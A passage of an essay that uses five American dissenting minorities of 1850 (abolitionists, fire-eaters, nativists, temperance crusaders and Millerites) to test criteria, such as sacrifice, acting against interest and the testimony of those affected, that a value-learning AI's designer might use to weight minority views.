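These findings concern what persuades people. Devout parents in different religions pass on beliefs that contradict each other, so displays must spread some false beliefs as well as true ones. Giving extra weight to displays also risks double counting. Gerrit Smith, a rich New York landowner, joined the abolitionists after a mob broke up their convention at Utica in 1835. A value learner that consulted Smith would already be counting the effect of the abolitionists' courage on him, so giving them extra weight for courage would count it again.

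### What the groups had lost by 1850

Lovejoy was the best-known abolitionist victim, but others suffered too. A Boston mob nearly lynched Garrison in 1835. In 1843 a mob in Pendleton, Indiana, broke Frederick Douglass's hand. Charles Torrey, a Massachusetts minister, died in a Maryland prison in 1846 while serving a sentence for helping slaves escape. Still, most members of the American Anti-Slavery Society probably risked little more than their neighbours' disapproval. A grader who looks only at martyrs gives large movements an advantage, because they have more members who might become martyrs.

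Temperance crusaders seldom faced danger, but George Cheever, a minister in Salem, Massachusetts, did. In 1835 he published a satire about a church deacon who ran a distillery. A local deacon who also ran a distillery recognised himself in it. The deacon's foreman whipped Cheever in the street, and a court jailed Cheever for libel.

The nativists also mourned their dead. George Shiffler, a young leather worker, died on 6 May 1844 when shooting broke out around a nativist rally in Kensington, an Irish district just outside Philadelphia. Nativists treated him as a martyr, and a street gang took his name. The riots that May and July killed at least twenty people, including Irish Catholics and soldiers, and nativist crowds burned two Catholic churches.

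Shiffler and Lovejoy both lost their lives, but Shiffler's death is weaker evidence of conviction. Lovejoy had already lost three presses and knew what might happen to anyone who guarded a fourth, while Shiffler, a young man at a rally, may not have expected gunfire. A grader should give more credit for losses that people foresaw and could have avoided. Some nativists would still earn credit under this rule, because they went back to Kensington the next day knowing the danger. But many of them went to attack the Irish, and willingness to fight is poor evidence that a cause is just.

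The fire-eaters had given up the least. In 1848 Yancey walked out of the Democratic national convention after it rejected his demands on slavery in the territories, and only one other delegate followed him. That probably set back his career in the party. Rhett entered the United States Senate on 18 December 1850, so his extremism had not ruined him. Ruffin, who owned 125 people in two Virginia counties in 1850, had sacrificed very little to defend slavery.

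Ruffin shot himself in June 1865 because he would not live under Northern rule. His suicide is about as strong as evidence of sincerity gets, but it does not improve his case for slavery. Although someone grading in 1850 could not have used this evidence, it is useful for checking sincerity as a criterion.

### Sorting out the stories about the Millerites

Popular histories describe Millerites in white robes waiting on hilltops and rooftops, or leaping from trees. The historian Howe, in *The Second Coming of Christ in 1844*, treats the robes as a legend but accepts that many believers quit their jobs, closed their businesses and left crops in the fields. Some who had cheated others handed money to banks or the United States Treasury.

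Land (1994), in *The Historians and the Millerites*, traces much of the legend to a popular book that Clara Endicott Sears published in 1924. Sears relied partly on memories, some second-hand, of events eighty years earlier, and textbooks repeated her stories. Francis Nichol, the editor of the Seventh-day Adventist church paper, replied in 1944 that the tales of robes and insanity rested on rumour. Most reviewers disliked his partisan tone but found his arguments convincing. The historian David Rowe later concluded that Nichol had sometimes misinterpreted evidence on purpose and that nobody could prove his case. On insanity, at least, Ronald and Janet Numbers independently supported Nichol, finding that Millerites were no more prone to mental illness than their neighbours.

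Newspapers of the 1840s were no more careful than Sears. In *The End of the World*, Wait (1993) reprints a report that a New Hampshire man named Shortridge put on an ascension robe, jumped from a tall tree and broke his neck. The original report said that Shortridge had long been mentally ill, and the paper that copied it noted that another paper doubted the story. Wait also quotes a report that two New Hampshire justices of the peace returned their commissions because they expected to "go up with the Millerites". That second report seems to have started in a newspaper that printed almost any story against the movement.

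Friendly sources, however, support the general picture of abandoned work. The Adventist history *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4* also describes justices returning commissions, merchants closing their shops and farmers leaving potatoes undug in October 1844. According to one Adventist account, a New York farmer named Guilford mortgaged his land to support the preaching and left a twelve-acre potato field unharvested. Adventist writers may have enjoyed telling such stories as proof of faith, so the stories don't run entirely against their interests. But the writers also had good reason to play down anything that looked fanatical, and even Nichol admitted that the movement "was troubled with fanatics", as quoted in American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday*.

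The Millerites also lost friends and churches. Taylor, in *Origins of Millerite Separatism*, dates the height of the conflict to the summer of 1843, when the evangelist Charles Fitch preached a sermon that set believers against their congregations. Many then left, and Howe notes that churches expelled many others. Taylor adds that most of these people had already been unhappy in their churches, which would have made leaving easier.

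Nobody knows what share of Miller's followers gave up property or work. Early in the movement, its leaders told them to carry on with their daily affairs. But on the surviving evidence, the Millerites seem to have sacrificed as readily as the abolitionists, and perhaps more so.

### From sincere to right

A useful measure of a criterion is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often groups that are right pass it than groups that are wrong. Suppose a country has 100 dissenting groups, 10 right and 90 wrong, and 60% of each kind make serious sacrifices. If sacrifice is the criterion, 6 right groups and 54 wrong ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a group that passes has a 10% chance of being right (6 in 60), the same as before the designer considered its sacrifices.

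Sacrifice would be more informative if many of the wrong groups were frauds. If half of the 90 wrong groups were moneymaking schemes whose members gave up nothing, only 27 wrong groups would pass, and the chance that a passing group was right would rise to 6 in 33, or about 18%. The criterion is therefore useful where frauds are common, but none of the five minorities of 1850 was a fraud. In the Millerites' case, Wait finds that the profits from Himes's publishing went back into the movement.

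Nobody has counted how often right and wrong movements sacrifice, so the assumption of equal rates could be mistaken. The rates might differ because people about to lose their homes or livelihoods have a strong incentive to check their beliefs first. But afterwards they also have a strong incentive to believe that the loss was worth it. In 1956 the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues used the Millerites as an example of people so committed that failure could make them hold their beliefs more firmly. Land points out that Festinger and his colleagues seem to have taken their facts entirely from Nichol's defence, so the example is weaker than its fame suggests, although the incentive is familiar without it.

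The killing of Joseph Smith, the founder of the Mormon church, makes the equal-rates assumption look reasonable. A mob shot him in June 1844 in the jail at Carthage, Illinois. He was there because he had ordered the destruction of a newspaper press that criticised him, whereas Lovejoy had died protecting one. Both men had endured years of hostility and could have escaped it by giving up their work. Anyone who takes Lovejoy's death as evidence that abolition was right has to take Smith's as evidence for his revelations, which few people outside his church would do.

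### Acting against one's own interest

A narrower criterion would give extra weight only to people who changed sides against their own material interests. Self-interest cannot explain their change, so the reason must be something else, and it may have been better evidence. By contrast, self-interest is enough to explain why Thomas Cooper went from attacking the slave trade to defending slavery, since he had become a slaveholder.

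James Birney moved in the other direction. He had owned a cotton plantation in Alabama and worked for the Colonization Society before he freed his remaining slaves in 1834 and became an immediatist. Hostile neighbours prevented him from publishing an antislavery newspaper in his native Kentucky, and after he moved to Cincinnati a mob wrecked his press there in 1836. Three years later he freed twenty-one more people, inherited from his father. At the average price of nearly $400, they would have sold for about $8,000. His record is mixed, because in the 1820s he had sold most of his field hands, along with the plantation, to pay his debts. Even so, he lost money, his home and a promising career in Southern politics.

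Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in a wealthy slaveholding family in Charleston. They had less property to lose than Birney did, but they gave up their place in Charleston society. After Angelina's appeal of 1836, the city's authorities warned that she could not safely return. The sisters are probably more valuable as witnesses than as examples of financial sacrifice. They had seen how respectable families treated slaves, and their ties to family and friends gave them reason to keep quiet.

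How much a sacrifice shows about someone's sincerity depends on when it was made and who bore it. John Randolph, a Virginia politician, freed nearly 400 people in his will. He kept the use of their labour until he died in 1833, and his heirs bore the loss. The will is some evidence about his conscience, but much weaker evidence than freeing them at forty would have been.

The same question about cost helps with the Millerites, some of whom gave away everything they owned. An outsider would say they acted against their material interests, but they expected to need no money after October. Birney, by contrast, expected to be poorer for the rest of his life. If the criterion requires people to expect to live with their losses, it excludes most Millerite sacrifices. Evangelical abolitionists such as Brisbane also hoped for a reward in heaven, so a strict grader might object to counting their sacrifices.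 But slaveholders who attended the same churches hoped for the same reward, and only the abolitionists thought they had to free enslaved people to earn it.

Fire-eaters earn almost no credit under this criterion because so many of them owned slaves. Nativists had former Catholics who denounced their old church, but some of them profited from doing so. The most famous, Maria Monk, published a best-selling account in 1836 of alleged crimes in a Montreal convent where she claimed to have been a nun. The New York editor William Stone visited the convent that year and found that it did not match her description. Monk had never been a nun there. A grader therefore needs to establish that a convert really belonged to the other side and lost more than they gained by switching.

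Temperance does much better. Edward Delavan of Albany had been a wine merchant before he spent a large part of his fortune on temperance publications. Theobald Mathew came from a family with interests in distilling, and his campaign in Ireland damaged his relatives' business. The American Temperance Society claimed in the 1830s that thousands of distillers and merchants had left the trade. The Society had an obvious reason to overcount, some of those businesses may have closed because demand was falling, and according to Hampel's history, few sellers closed voluntarily. But even a few dozen who left out of conviction would be comparable to the number of slaveholders who became abolitionists.

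Converted drinkers are a different kind of witness. Six of them founded the Washingtonians in a Baltimore tavern in April 1840, and thousands more followed. Giving up drink was hard, but it was hardly against a labourer's material interest, since one who managed it usually had more money, better health and a happier family. His testimony still supports the claim that heavy drinking does serious harm, because he knew what drink had done to him.

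The drinkers and distillers add little to the case for a ban. A distiller who closes his still shows that he thinks selling spirits is wrong, but not that he thinks the law should stop his neighbour from selling them. Birney's conduct supports more of the abolitionist programme, because he freed people without compensation and then asked other owners to do the same.

Acting against interest therefore seems to have a likelihood ratio above 1, though probably not far above it. The 1850 census counted about 350,000 slaveholders, and only a tiny fraction ever became abolitionists. In a group that large, a few people will convert to almost anything, and abolitionist editors publicized the conversions to their side. A fairer test would count conversions in both directions and exclude those, like Cooper's, that benefited the convert.

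### Confidence

Confidence doesn't help in choosing among the five minorities, because the list includes only confident groups. Garrison opened his newspaper in 1831 by promising not to "retreat a single inch", and Miller declared himself "fully convinced" that Christ would come by March 1844.

Asking how carefully people became confident doesn't help much either. According to American Heritage, Miller reached his date in 1818, spent five years weighing objections to it and waited another eight before lecturing on it. His four other methods of calculation also gave 1843. Someone who met him in 1831 might well have thought his certainty was justified.

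Confidence can be informative when a person has made many predictions and others can check how often the confident ones came true. Moral claims seldom allow such a check. If a value learner weighted people's answers by how sure they said they were, anyone willing to exaggerate would gain influence.

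## The testimony of the people affected

An observer who looks at sacrifice and confidence learns about the campaigners, but many of the campaigners of 1850 were arguing about other people's lives. Garrison had never been a slave, and few nativists had been immigrants. An observer could instead have asked enslaved people, women with drunken husbands, and the immigrants whom nativists wanted to make wait twenty-one years for the vote.

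A slaveholder had reasons to accept this criterion before he knew whom it would favour. Americans had rebelled against Britain over taxes imposed by a Parliament in which they had no members. Calhoun had argued since the tariff disputes of the late 1820s that a national majority should not burden one part of the country without that part's consent.

### Who bears the burden and who gets a say

To apply the criterion, a grader takes the disputed practice or proposal and works through four steps:

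1. List the people who bear its burden.
2. Check whether their judgments already count, for example through votes or testimony in court.
3. Collect their testimony from before the cut-off, including what they did as well as what they said.
4. If their judgments do not already count, give extra weight to the minority whose claim they support.

Checking who already has a say matters because almost every reform burdens somebody. Slaveholders stood to lose about $1.2 billion through emancipation, so they were an affected party too. But their judgments already counted for more than their share, because they could vote and the Constitution counted three-fifths of their slaves when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which gave the slave states about twenty extra members. The slaves' own judgments counted for nothing. They could not vote or testify against white people in Southern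 courts, and the Fugitive Slave Act barred anyone accused of being a runaway from testifying even at their own hearing.

Even so, a complaint isn't right just because the people making it bear a burden and lack votes. Most convicts would rather be free, but that doesn't show that prisons should close. The grader has to ask why these people bear the burden. A convict is in prison because a court found that he had committed a crime, whereas most American slaves were slaves because their mothers had been.

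### Opposition to slavery if everyone counted

The 1850 US census counted about 23.2 million people, of whom 3.2 million were enslaved and 20 million were free. If 3% of free people, or 600,000, opposed slavery, and every enslaved person did too, there would have been 3.8 million opponents, or about 16% of the population, but an observer who consulted only free people would have reported 3%.

Both assumptions are guesses. The American Anti-Slavery Society claimed between 1% and 2% of Americans as members in 1838, and nobody polled the slaves, many of whom were small children. If only 1% of free people opposed slavery, total opposition would still be nearly 15%. The guess about slaves matters more, since total opposition would fall to about 13% if a quarter of them had no objection. The final census totals also came out after the cut-off, but the 1840 figures, 2.5 million slaves among 17.1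 million people, give 17% on the original assumptions.

Nearly 58% of the people in South Carolina were slaves, so on the same assumptions, most of the state's people opposed slavery. Rhett and his allies defended it while claiming to speak for the state.

Counting the slaves also reduces how much extra weight the opponents of slavery would need. Each person would have to count about 32 times for 3% of people to match the other 97%, but only about 5 times for 16% to match the rest. A designer can consult everyone without deciding who is right, so they should probably check who is missing, including from the people who rate an AI system's answers, before giving anyone extra weight. But 16% is still a minority, so a value learner that counted every American equally in 1850 could still have learned to favor slavery.

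### Anderson on power and moral judgment

Giving the people affected more than equal weight needs a further justification, because they have a stake in the answer too. Anderson, who found that abstract argument did little to correct slaveholders, offers one based on the effects of power. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, she argues that people who can enforce their wishes and answer to nobody find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. In Tam's summary of her view, they bend the facts or the principles to make their duties easier, often without noticing. A planter who wanted unpaid labour could come to believe that his slaves needed a master, and no slave could safely contradict him.

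Anderson's remedy, which Tam calls democratic moral inquiry, is for people without power to take part as equals and make claims that the powerful have to answer. Words are often not enough, because the powerful can ignore them, so she also counts boycotts, strikes and disobedience as ways to make these claims. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, she includes small acts by enslaved people on plantations, such as breaking tools, walking off without a pass, or killing and eating one of the master's pigs. She treats each act as a declaration that the person did not accept slavery.

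Anderson thinks of justice as a set of rules that everyone living under them could freely accept. In *A Epistemologia da Justiça* (2024), a Portuguese translation of a 2020 essay, she turns this into a test that observers can apply. An institution is unjust if it would lose its support without force or false claims. They don't need a complete moral theory to investigate whether slaves stayed because they agreed to or because somebody would whip them if they left.

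Philosophers often claim that oppressed people know things that others do not. Haslanger (2023), in *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values*, describes this as a claim about both factual and moral knowledge. The factual part is easy to accept, since a field hand knew more than a Boston minister about what happened on plantations. It is less obvious that suffering under a practice makes someone a better judge of right and wrong, since a slave had as strong a motive to condemn slavery as his master had to defend it. Anderson's best reply is that the master's bias had gone unchecked for two centuries, and that the slave's testimony was the obvious check on it. She claims only that the conclusions of inquiry that includes such testimony deserve more confidence than those of powerful people talking among themselves, not that they are always true.

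Her argument also applies within the abolitionist movement. White abolitionists tended to describe slavery as cruelty and deprivation, which made sympathy and protection seem the right response. Black abolitionists answered that they wanted equality, with full legal and political rights. An observer who asked only white opponents of slavery might have concluded that kind treatment and gradual emancipation would meet most of their objections to slavery.

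### The claim that slaves were content

Defenders of slavery had their own account of what slaves thought. The South Carolina jurist William Harper wrote in 1837 that slaves submitted to their position cheerfully. If he was right, the testimony of the people affected would count against the abolitionists.

Anderson considers the steady flow of escapes powerful evidence against the proslavery claim that slaves lived better than free workers in the North. If the claim were true, some free workers should have gone south and asked for masters, and many runaways should have given up and gone home, but nothing like that happened. Macmillan's *Abolitionists and the American Ideal* mentions Harriet Tubman, who escaped from Maryland in 1849 and went back repeatedly to lead other people out.

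The small number of escapes from slavery was poor evidence that those who stayed were content, though a defender of slavery could cite it. In 1850 census takers recorded about a thousand escapes in the previous year, or roughly one for every 3,200 slaves. Someone who ran had to get past patrols and dogs, often across hundreds of miles, and usually left a family behind. From September 1850 federal law also made it easier for owners to recover runaways who had reached free cities such as Boston.

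In 1851, just after the cut-off, the Southern physician Samuel Cartwright offered another explanation, that runaways suffered from a mental disease, "drapetomania", which caused them to flee. Anderson describes a mocking reply in a Buffalo medical journal in 1855, in which H. B. Hunt wondered why the disease only made people run north.

By the cut-off an observer could also have read accounts by former slaves. Frederick Douglass published his *Narrative* in 1845, William Wells Brown in 1847 and Henry Bibb in 1849. (Solomon Northup and Harriet Jacobs, whom Anderson also cites, published later.) All three men described whippings, hunger and the sale of relatives. Harper defended such sales by claiming that black people lacked family affections and so did not much mind being separated.

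Slaveholders' own newspaper advertisements contradicted him. An owner seeking a runaway would often suggest looking near the plantation where the man's wife or mother lived, and might describe the man by the scars on his back. Theodore Weld collected many such notices in *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), with help from the Grimké sisters. The owners had no wish to help abolitionists, and they had a financial reason to be accurate.

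### Why white readers doubted the witnesses

Case (2022), in *Frederick Douglass and the Challenge of Seeing Clearly*, writes that most white people in the 1840s had never heard a black speaker. Those who did hear one often refused to believe what they heard. Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, distinguishes two prejudices. Some listeners distrusted the speakers because they were black, and doubted that Douglass had ever been a slave. Others disbelieved the stories themselves because they could not imagine fellow Christians behaving so cruelly.

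Lowe argues that these prejudices protect each other. The best evidence against a false belief about slaves would come from slaves, but the people who hold that belief also believe that slaves are liars. *Slave Narratives and Epistemic Injustice* (Graham, Arthur and colleagues, 2022) studies this treatment of witnesses and goes further, arguing that American slavery could not have worked without it.

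Lowe also notices that the distrust was selective, since slaveholders believed what slaves told them about crops. If an owner trusted a man's report on a cotton field but called him a natural liar when he described a whipping, the owner's distrust had little to do with the man's honesty. A fair grader would trust a witness on the disputed question as much as opponents already trust him on others.

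Checking testimony still matters, because some of it proved unreliable. In 1838 the American Anti-Slavery Society published the story of a fugitive named James Williams, but withdrew it within months, after an Alabama editor showed that Williams had got names and places wrong. Douglass's account proved much more reliable. He gave the real names of his owners, although this made it easier for them to find him. A. C. C. Thompson, a white man who had known him in Maryland, wrote to a newspaper to defend the people Douglass had accused. Thompson insisted that the slave he remembered, Frederick Bailey, was too uneducated to have written such a book. This confirmed that Douglass had been a slave, and Douglass publicly thanked him for it.

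### Testimony under threat

Visitors to the South did meet slaves who said they were content. Douglass explained why in his *Narrative*. His owner's employer, Colonel Lloyd, had so many slaves that he did not know them all by sight. One day he met a man on the road and asked who his master was and how he was treated. The man, who didn't recognise him, said that he belonged to Colonel Lloyd, who treated him badly and worked him too hard. A few weeks later the overseer told the man that he was to be sold to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. Because of such punishments, Douglass wrote, slaves almost always told strangers that they were contented and their masters kind. *Frederick Douglass's Political Theory of the Powerless* (Lesch, 2025) quotes his remark that even a slave who only looked dissatisfied was said to have the devil in him and to need whipping.

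A threat affects how much we can learn from what people say. Suppose a visitor asks 100 discontented slaves and 100 contented ones whether they are content. 90 of the discontented slaves say yes out of fear, and 99 of the contented ones also say yes. The visitor learns almost nothing from a yes, since contented slaves give that answer only 1.1 times as often as discontented ones. A complaint is ten times as likely to come from a discontented slave, because 10 of them complain and only 1 contented slave does. The visitor should therefore give much more weight to complaints than to reassurances, and the most weight to people no master can punish.

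Anderson notes that unjust governments can do the reverse and give coerced witnesses too much credit. During the civil rights movement, white officials in North Carolina sought out black people who said they were satisfied with segregation but who knew they would lose their jobs if they said otherwise. Proslavery writers seem to have had trouble finding even witnesses like these. Anderson cites the historian James Oakes, who found that in all the Southern literature on managing slaves, no writer could name a slave whom an argument for slavery had genuinely convinced. Masters had every reason to publicise such a person, so the lack of examples is some evidence that few, if any, existed.

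A designer could easily misuse this reasoning. If complaints prove oppression, and contented answers prove that people are too frightened to complain, then every answer supports the reformers. Lesch reads Douglass as holding that slaves never accept slavery as right but can grow used to it, which adds to the difficulty because some might give a contented answer without fear. A grader should therefore discount contented answers only where separate evidence shows that people are punished for complaining, and should look at what people say after the threat has gone.

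Fugitives had mostly escaped the threat, but they were not a typical sample, because the people who hated slavery most were presumably the most likely to run. Former slaves who had bought their freedom or received it from an owner are a useful check on the fugitives' testimony. If slavery had suited most slaves, many of these people should have spoken well of it, but a grader in 1850 would have found hardly any who did.

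Free black Americans disagreed about much else. Henry Highland Garnet, who had escaped from Maryland as a child, told a national convention of black leaders in Buffalo in 1843 that slaves should resist their masters, by force if necessary. Douglass spoke against him, and the convention declined by one vote to endorse the speech. As Macmillan notes, some free black Americans worked with the Colonization Society or planned to move to Canada or Haiti, while most leaders wanted to stay and fight for equal treatment. Their testimony therefore strongly supports the claims that slavery was wrong and that black Americans deserved equal rights, but it does not settle which tactics were right.

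### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Tam uses one of Anderson's own examples to dispute her account of how participation corrects moral errors. Between 1787 and 1807, a British movement persuaded Parliament to ban the slave trade. Anderson credits the movement with teaching powerful people what the trade was like and why it was wrong. But most of those who founded the societies, signed the petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons. The slaves were thousands of miles away in the Caribbean and had no equal or direct part in the campaign. In Tam's view, the campaigners represented the slaves, who never got to confront the traders on equal terms.

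Anderson's defenders can reply that slaves had rebelled in the colonies, and that campaigners relied on what former slaves told them. The Sons of Africa, a group of black Londoners, also joined the campaign. Its members included Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, both former slaves whose books helped to refute claims that black people were incapable of freedom. Tam accepts this, but answers that slaves had always rebelled, so rebellion cannot explain why opinion changed in those twenty years, and that black campaigners were too few to make the movement democratic in Anderson's sense.

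They also disagree about John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises the lecture in which Anderson presents him as having no scruples about the trade until abolitionists challenged it. Tam points to a disputed claim that Newton had changed his mind before the movement began, and argues that he was unusual anyway because he had profited from the trade, while most of the public had not. Tam says that the British already knew slavery was wrong, and that British defenders of the trade talked about the economy and seldom claimed that Africans were unfit for freedom.

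Tam seems right that a society can improve without much participation by the people it is harming. That weakens Anderson's explanation of moral progress in Britain, but it is less of a problem for the criterion, which treats testimony as evidence whether or not it influenced Parliament. Tam's account of Cugoano even supports the criterion. Tam describes him as an outlier because he wanted to abolish slavery itself, while the campaigners asked only for an end to the slave trade. A designer who gave extra weight in 1787 to the people affected would have sided with Cugoano, whose position Parliament did not adopt until 1833.

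The case for the criterion is also stronger in America than in Britain. Tam's point about how British defenders of the slave trade argued does not apply to America, where Calhoun and Harper defended slavery by claiming that black people were inferior. White Americans disagreed about facts that slaves were in a position to report.

### Immigrants, drinkers and the rest

Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, admits that social movements are not inherently progressive, and suggests asking whether a movement is "speaking truth to power". All five minorities could have said they were doing so. Nativists thought they were defying the Pope, temperance crusaders attacked a rich liquor trade, and fire-eaters saw themselves as defending the South against a Northern majority. The four steps are harder to satisfy because a grader must establish who could vote or testify and what those people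 said.

| Minority | Who bears the burden | Did they have a say? | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolitionists | Slaves | No | Slavery is wrong |
| Fire-eaters | Slaves | No | Slavery is wrong |
| Nativists | Immigrants, above all Catholics | Only male citizens | Mostly against the nativists |
| Temperance crusaders, on the harm from drink | Drinkers and their families | Only the men | Mostly agreed |
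| Temperance crusaders, on a ban | Drinkers and sellers | Mostly yes | Divided |
| Millerites | Nobody in particular | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Nobody could ask slaves in 1850 what they thought of secession, but there is little doubt that they would have opposed it, because its leaders wanted it to protect slavery. The abolitionist demand to dissolve the Union is less clear-cut. Douglass still supported it at the cut-off, for the same reasons as Garrison.

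The criterion gives no result for the Millerites, which is an improvement on the criteria of sacrifice and impartiality. Their prediction imposed no burden on an identifiable group whose testimony could have settled the matter, since their neighbours could ignore it and any farms they gave away were their own.

Immigrants mostly opposed the nativists. In 1840 John Hughes, the Catholic bishop who led the church in New York, complained to the city's council that Catholics were paying taxes for schools whose books insulted their religion. Nativists could dismiss such testimony because they thought priests told Catholics what to say, and Hughes gave this view some support in 1841 when he publicly endorsed a list of candidates. A grader who discounts what slaves said under threat also has to take the nativists' complaint seriously and look for evidence of punishment. A bishop could scold a disobedient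 voter or perhaps refuse him the sacraments, which was far milder than a slaveholder's power to sell a slave's children. Immigrants also disagreed among themselves, and in the Philadelphia riots of 1844 some Irish Protestants sided with the nativists.

The people affected by drink were much more divided. Wives and children bore much of the harm and had no vote. About half the members of temperance societies were women, and many women signed petitions against liquor licences. Some drinkers agreed about the harm. John Gough, a bookbinder who had drunk himself into destitution, published an account of it in 1845 and became the movement's most popular speaker. The criterion therefore supports the claim that heavy drinking does serious harm.

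A ban would have burdened a different set of people. Moderate drinkers had not ruined anyone, and German immigrants saw nothing wrong with beer. Brewers and tavern keepers would have lost their livelihoods. Even the Washingtonians, who were reformed drinkers, had opposed legal force. In 1846 New York let its towns vote on liquor licences, and a large majority of them voted to refuse licences, but the legislature repealed the law the next year. Only men could vote, so the results leave out most of the people who lived with drinkers.

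A grader could try to settle this by comparing burdens. A wife whose husband drank his wages and beat her suffered more than a man would from losing his evening beer, and she had less say. That is a good reason to give her extra weight on whether the law should protect her. Her testimony is weaker evidence that prohibition was the right change, because she might have preferred a right to keep her own earnings, or to leave, over a ban on alcohol.

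### People and animals that cannot testify

Anderson's remedy also depends on people who can speak or resist. Infants, future generations and animals cannot take part in a moral argument as equals, but progress in how they are treated does not always require them to. Britain, for example, passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. Tam's account of the slave-trade campaign is encouraging because it describes people winning a reform mainly on behalf of others who were absent. Animal Charity Evaluators compares modern animal advocates to those British campaigners because both tried to win over people with little or no personal connection to the victims.

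For some of these groups, behaviour can partly replace words. A horse's flinch from a whip is evidence about pain, much as a person's escape from slavery is evidence about slavery, but the flinch doesn't show what the law should be. Future generations have no behaviour to observe yet, so a grader has to rely on someone who claims to speak for them.

Slaveholders made this kind of claim when they said that they knew their slaves' interests and looked after them. In 1854 the Mississippi lawyer Henry Hughes even called masters the legislative representatives of their slaves. A grader can exclude slaveholders by ruling that nobody may speak for people whose labour or property he is taking, or for people who can answer for themselves.

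These rules do much less to limit claims about the unborn. A temperance crusader could speak for the future children of drunkards, a nativist for later generations of Protestants, and a pro-slavery secessionist for white Southerners who would inherit plantations. The unborn could not contradict any of them. If claiming to represent the unborn were enough to earn a group extra weight, every group except the Millerites, who expected the world to end soon, could have qualified.

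## Evasion and suppression by the majority

An observer can check how a practice's living defenders behave when someone attacks it, but not what the unborn want. Defenders who hide evidence probably have a reason. A slaveholder who had studied law already knew a version of this criterion. In a London case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel, and a goldsmith's shop refused to return its stone. The judge told the jury to assume that it was the finest stone that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced it and showed otherwise.

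### Appiah's three signs

Appiah proposes three signs that later generations will condemn a practice:

- People have already heard the arguments against it.
- Its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral counterarguments.
- Its supporters avoid facts that might force them to face their part in it, which he calls "strategic ignorance".

To use the three signs as a criterion, a grader names the practice that each minority opposes and gives the minority extra weight if the practice shows all three. Appiah found the signs by looking back at practices such as slavery, so the other four minorities are a better test of the criterion. They opposed drinking, admitting Catholic immigrants as citizens, the existing Union, and an ordinary religious life that ignored the imminent return of Christ they expected.

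The first sign does not help to choose between them. Four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had protested against slavery in 1688, so the arguments against it were familiar by 1850. But Protestants had been warning about the Pope's political ambitions since the Reformation, and preachers had condemned drunkenness for even longer. New England politicians had talked of leaving the Union during the War of 1812, and some Christians had expected the end of the world in the first century. The sign excludes only new complaints, so it would have excluded the Germantown protesters, who were right.

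### Slavery as a "positive good"

Appiah's example of the second sign is a slaveholder who says, "We've always had slaves, and how could we grow cotton without them?" Many Americans talked like this. Daniel Webster told the Senate in March 1850 that thousands of religious Southerners sincerely saw nothing unlawful in slavery (*The Constitution and the Union*, reprinted by Teaching American History). He thought perhaps more took "things as they are" and saw no way out, whatever they believed about slavery in the abstract.

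Calhoun, however, had defended slavery on moral grounds in a February 1837 Senate speech, which Teaching American History reprints as *Speech on Abolition Petitions*. He first argued that slavery, "good or bad", was so interwoven with Southern society that ending it would destroy the South. He then denied that it was an evil and called it "a positive good". He claimed that Black people had never been so civilised or so improved as under slavery, and that white Southerners were no less virtuous than Northerners. He also argued that every wealthy society lived partly on the labour of others, that an old or sick slave among his family was better off than a pauper in a European poorhouse, and that slavery spared the South the conflict between workers and employers.

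These are poor arguments that rest on false claims about how slaves lived, but they are moral arguments. On a strict reading, then, slavery in 1850 did not clearly show the second sign. It had shown the sign much more clearly at the founding, when, according to Webster, leading men in both North and South called slavery an evil. The number of slaves had since grown from almost 700,000 to 3.2 million. The criterion would therefore have favoured the abolitionists less as slavery spread and its defenders grew bolder. Any majority could remove the sign in the same way, by getting a few able people to write a moral defence.

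A grader could try to make the sign usable by counting what most defenders said, which seems more promising than looking at when the moral defence appeared. Ashbrook Center's *How and Why Did Slaveholders Restrict Free Speech?* (2025) describes slaveholders moving from "necessary evil" to "positive good" as abolitionist pressure grew. That shift looks like a search for an excuse, but honest people also produce new arguments when challenged, and few bother to defend what nobody is attacking. If Webster was right, a count would have found that the typical defence was still necessity and that Calhoun's was a minority view even among people who accepted slavery, but nobody in 1850 had surveyed them.

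The sign also counts appeals to necessity as evasions, though sometimes they aren't. Calhoun said that ending slavery would drench the country in blood and wipe out one of the races. If that had been true, it would have been a serious moral reason for caution. A grader has to investigate whether the alleged necessity is real, rather than examine the speaker's style of argument.

Some of the majority's moral arguments did not address the dissenters' claims. RealClearHistory's *Why Abolitionists Defended Free Speech* quotes the governor of Illinois, who said in 1837 that because the Bible enjoins peace and good will, it was "wicked and sinful" to agitate against slavery as some abolitionists did. His argument was an objection to how they campaigned, not a defence of slavery.

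### Avoiding uncomfortable facts

Appiah's third sign fits slavery better. He writes that people who ate sugar or wore cotton grown by slaves did not think about where it came from, and that abolitionists circulated detailed pictures of slave ships to make them think about it.

A grader still has to distinguish people who avoid facts from people who have never had access to them. *Moral Responsibility, Culpable Ignorance and Suppressed Disagreement* (2018) starts from the idea that ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it, and that one way to avoid blame is to notice when equally competent people disagree. A Boston cotton merchant who had never opened Weld's collection of slaveholders' advertisements had little excuse, because abolitionists were selling it in his city. A white woman in rural South Carolina might have had a better one. In her 1836 appeal, reprinted by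 Teaching American History, Angelina Grimké urged Southern women to read about slavery in the Bible, because local vigilance committees would probably not let them have anything else.

### Drinking, Catholics, the Union and the end of the world

Drinking shows all three signs. By 1850 almost every American had heard the case against it. Defenders of drinking had long relied on custom and necessity. Guests expected a drink at weddings and funerals, and farmers said that labourers would not bring in the harvest without rum. Some people who profited from drinking also avoided learning about the harm it did. A tavern keeper did not follow his customers home to see what happened there, and the Salem deacon who recognised himself in George Cheever's satire did not want to read about the effects of his distillery.

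Temperance therefore passes, but whether this is a false positive depends on which practice the grader is judging. Hardly anyone now thinks that employers should hand out rum during the working day, or that a man may spend his family's wages on drink, so the signs were right about much of the drinking of the time. They work less well for the legal sale of alcohol. The bad excuses people made for rum do not support prohibition, because opponents of a ban had a moral argument, independent of custom, that the law should not punish a moderate drinker for someone else's drunkenness.

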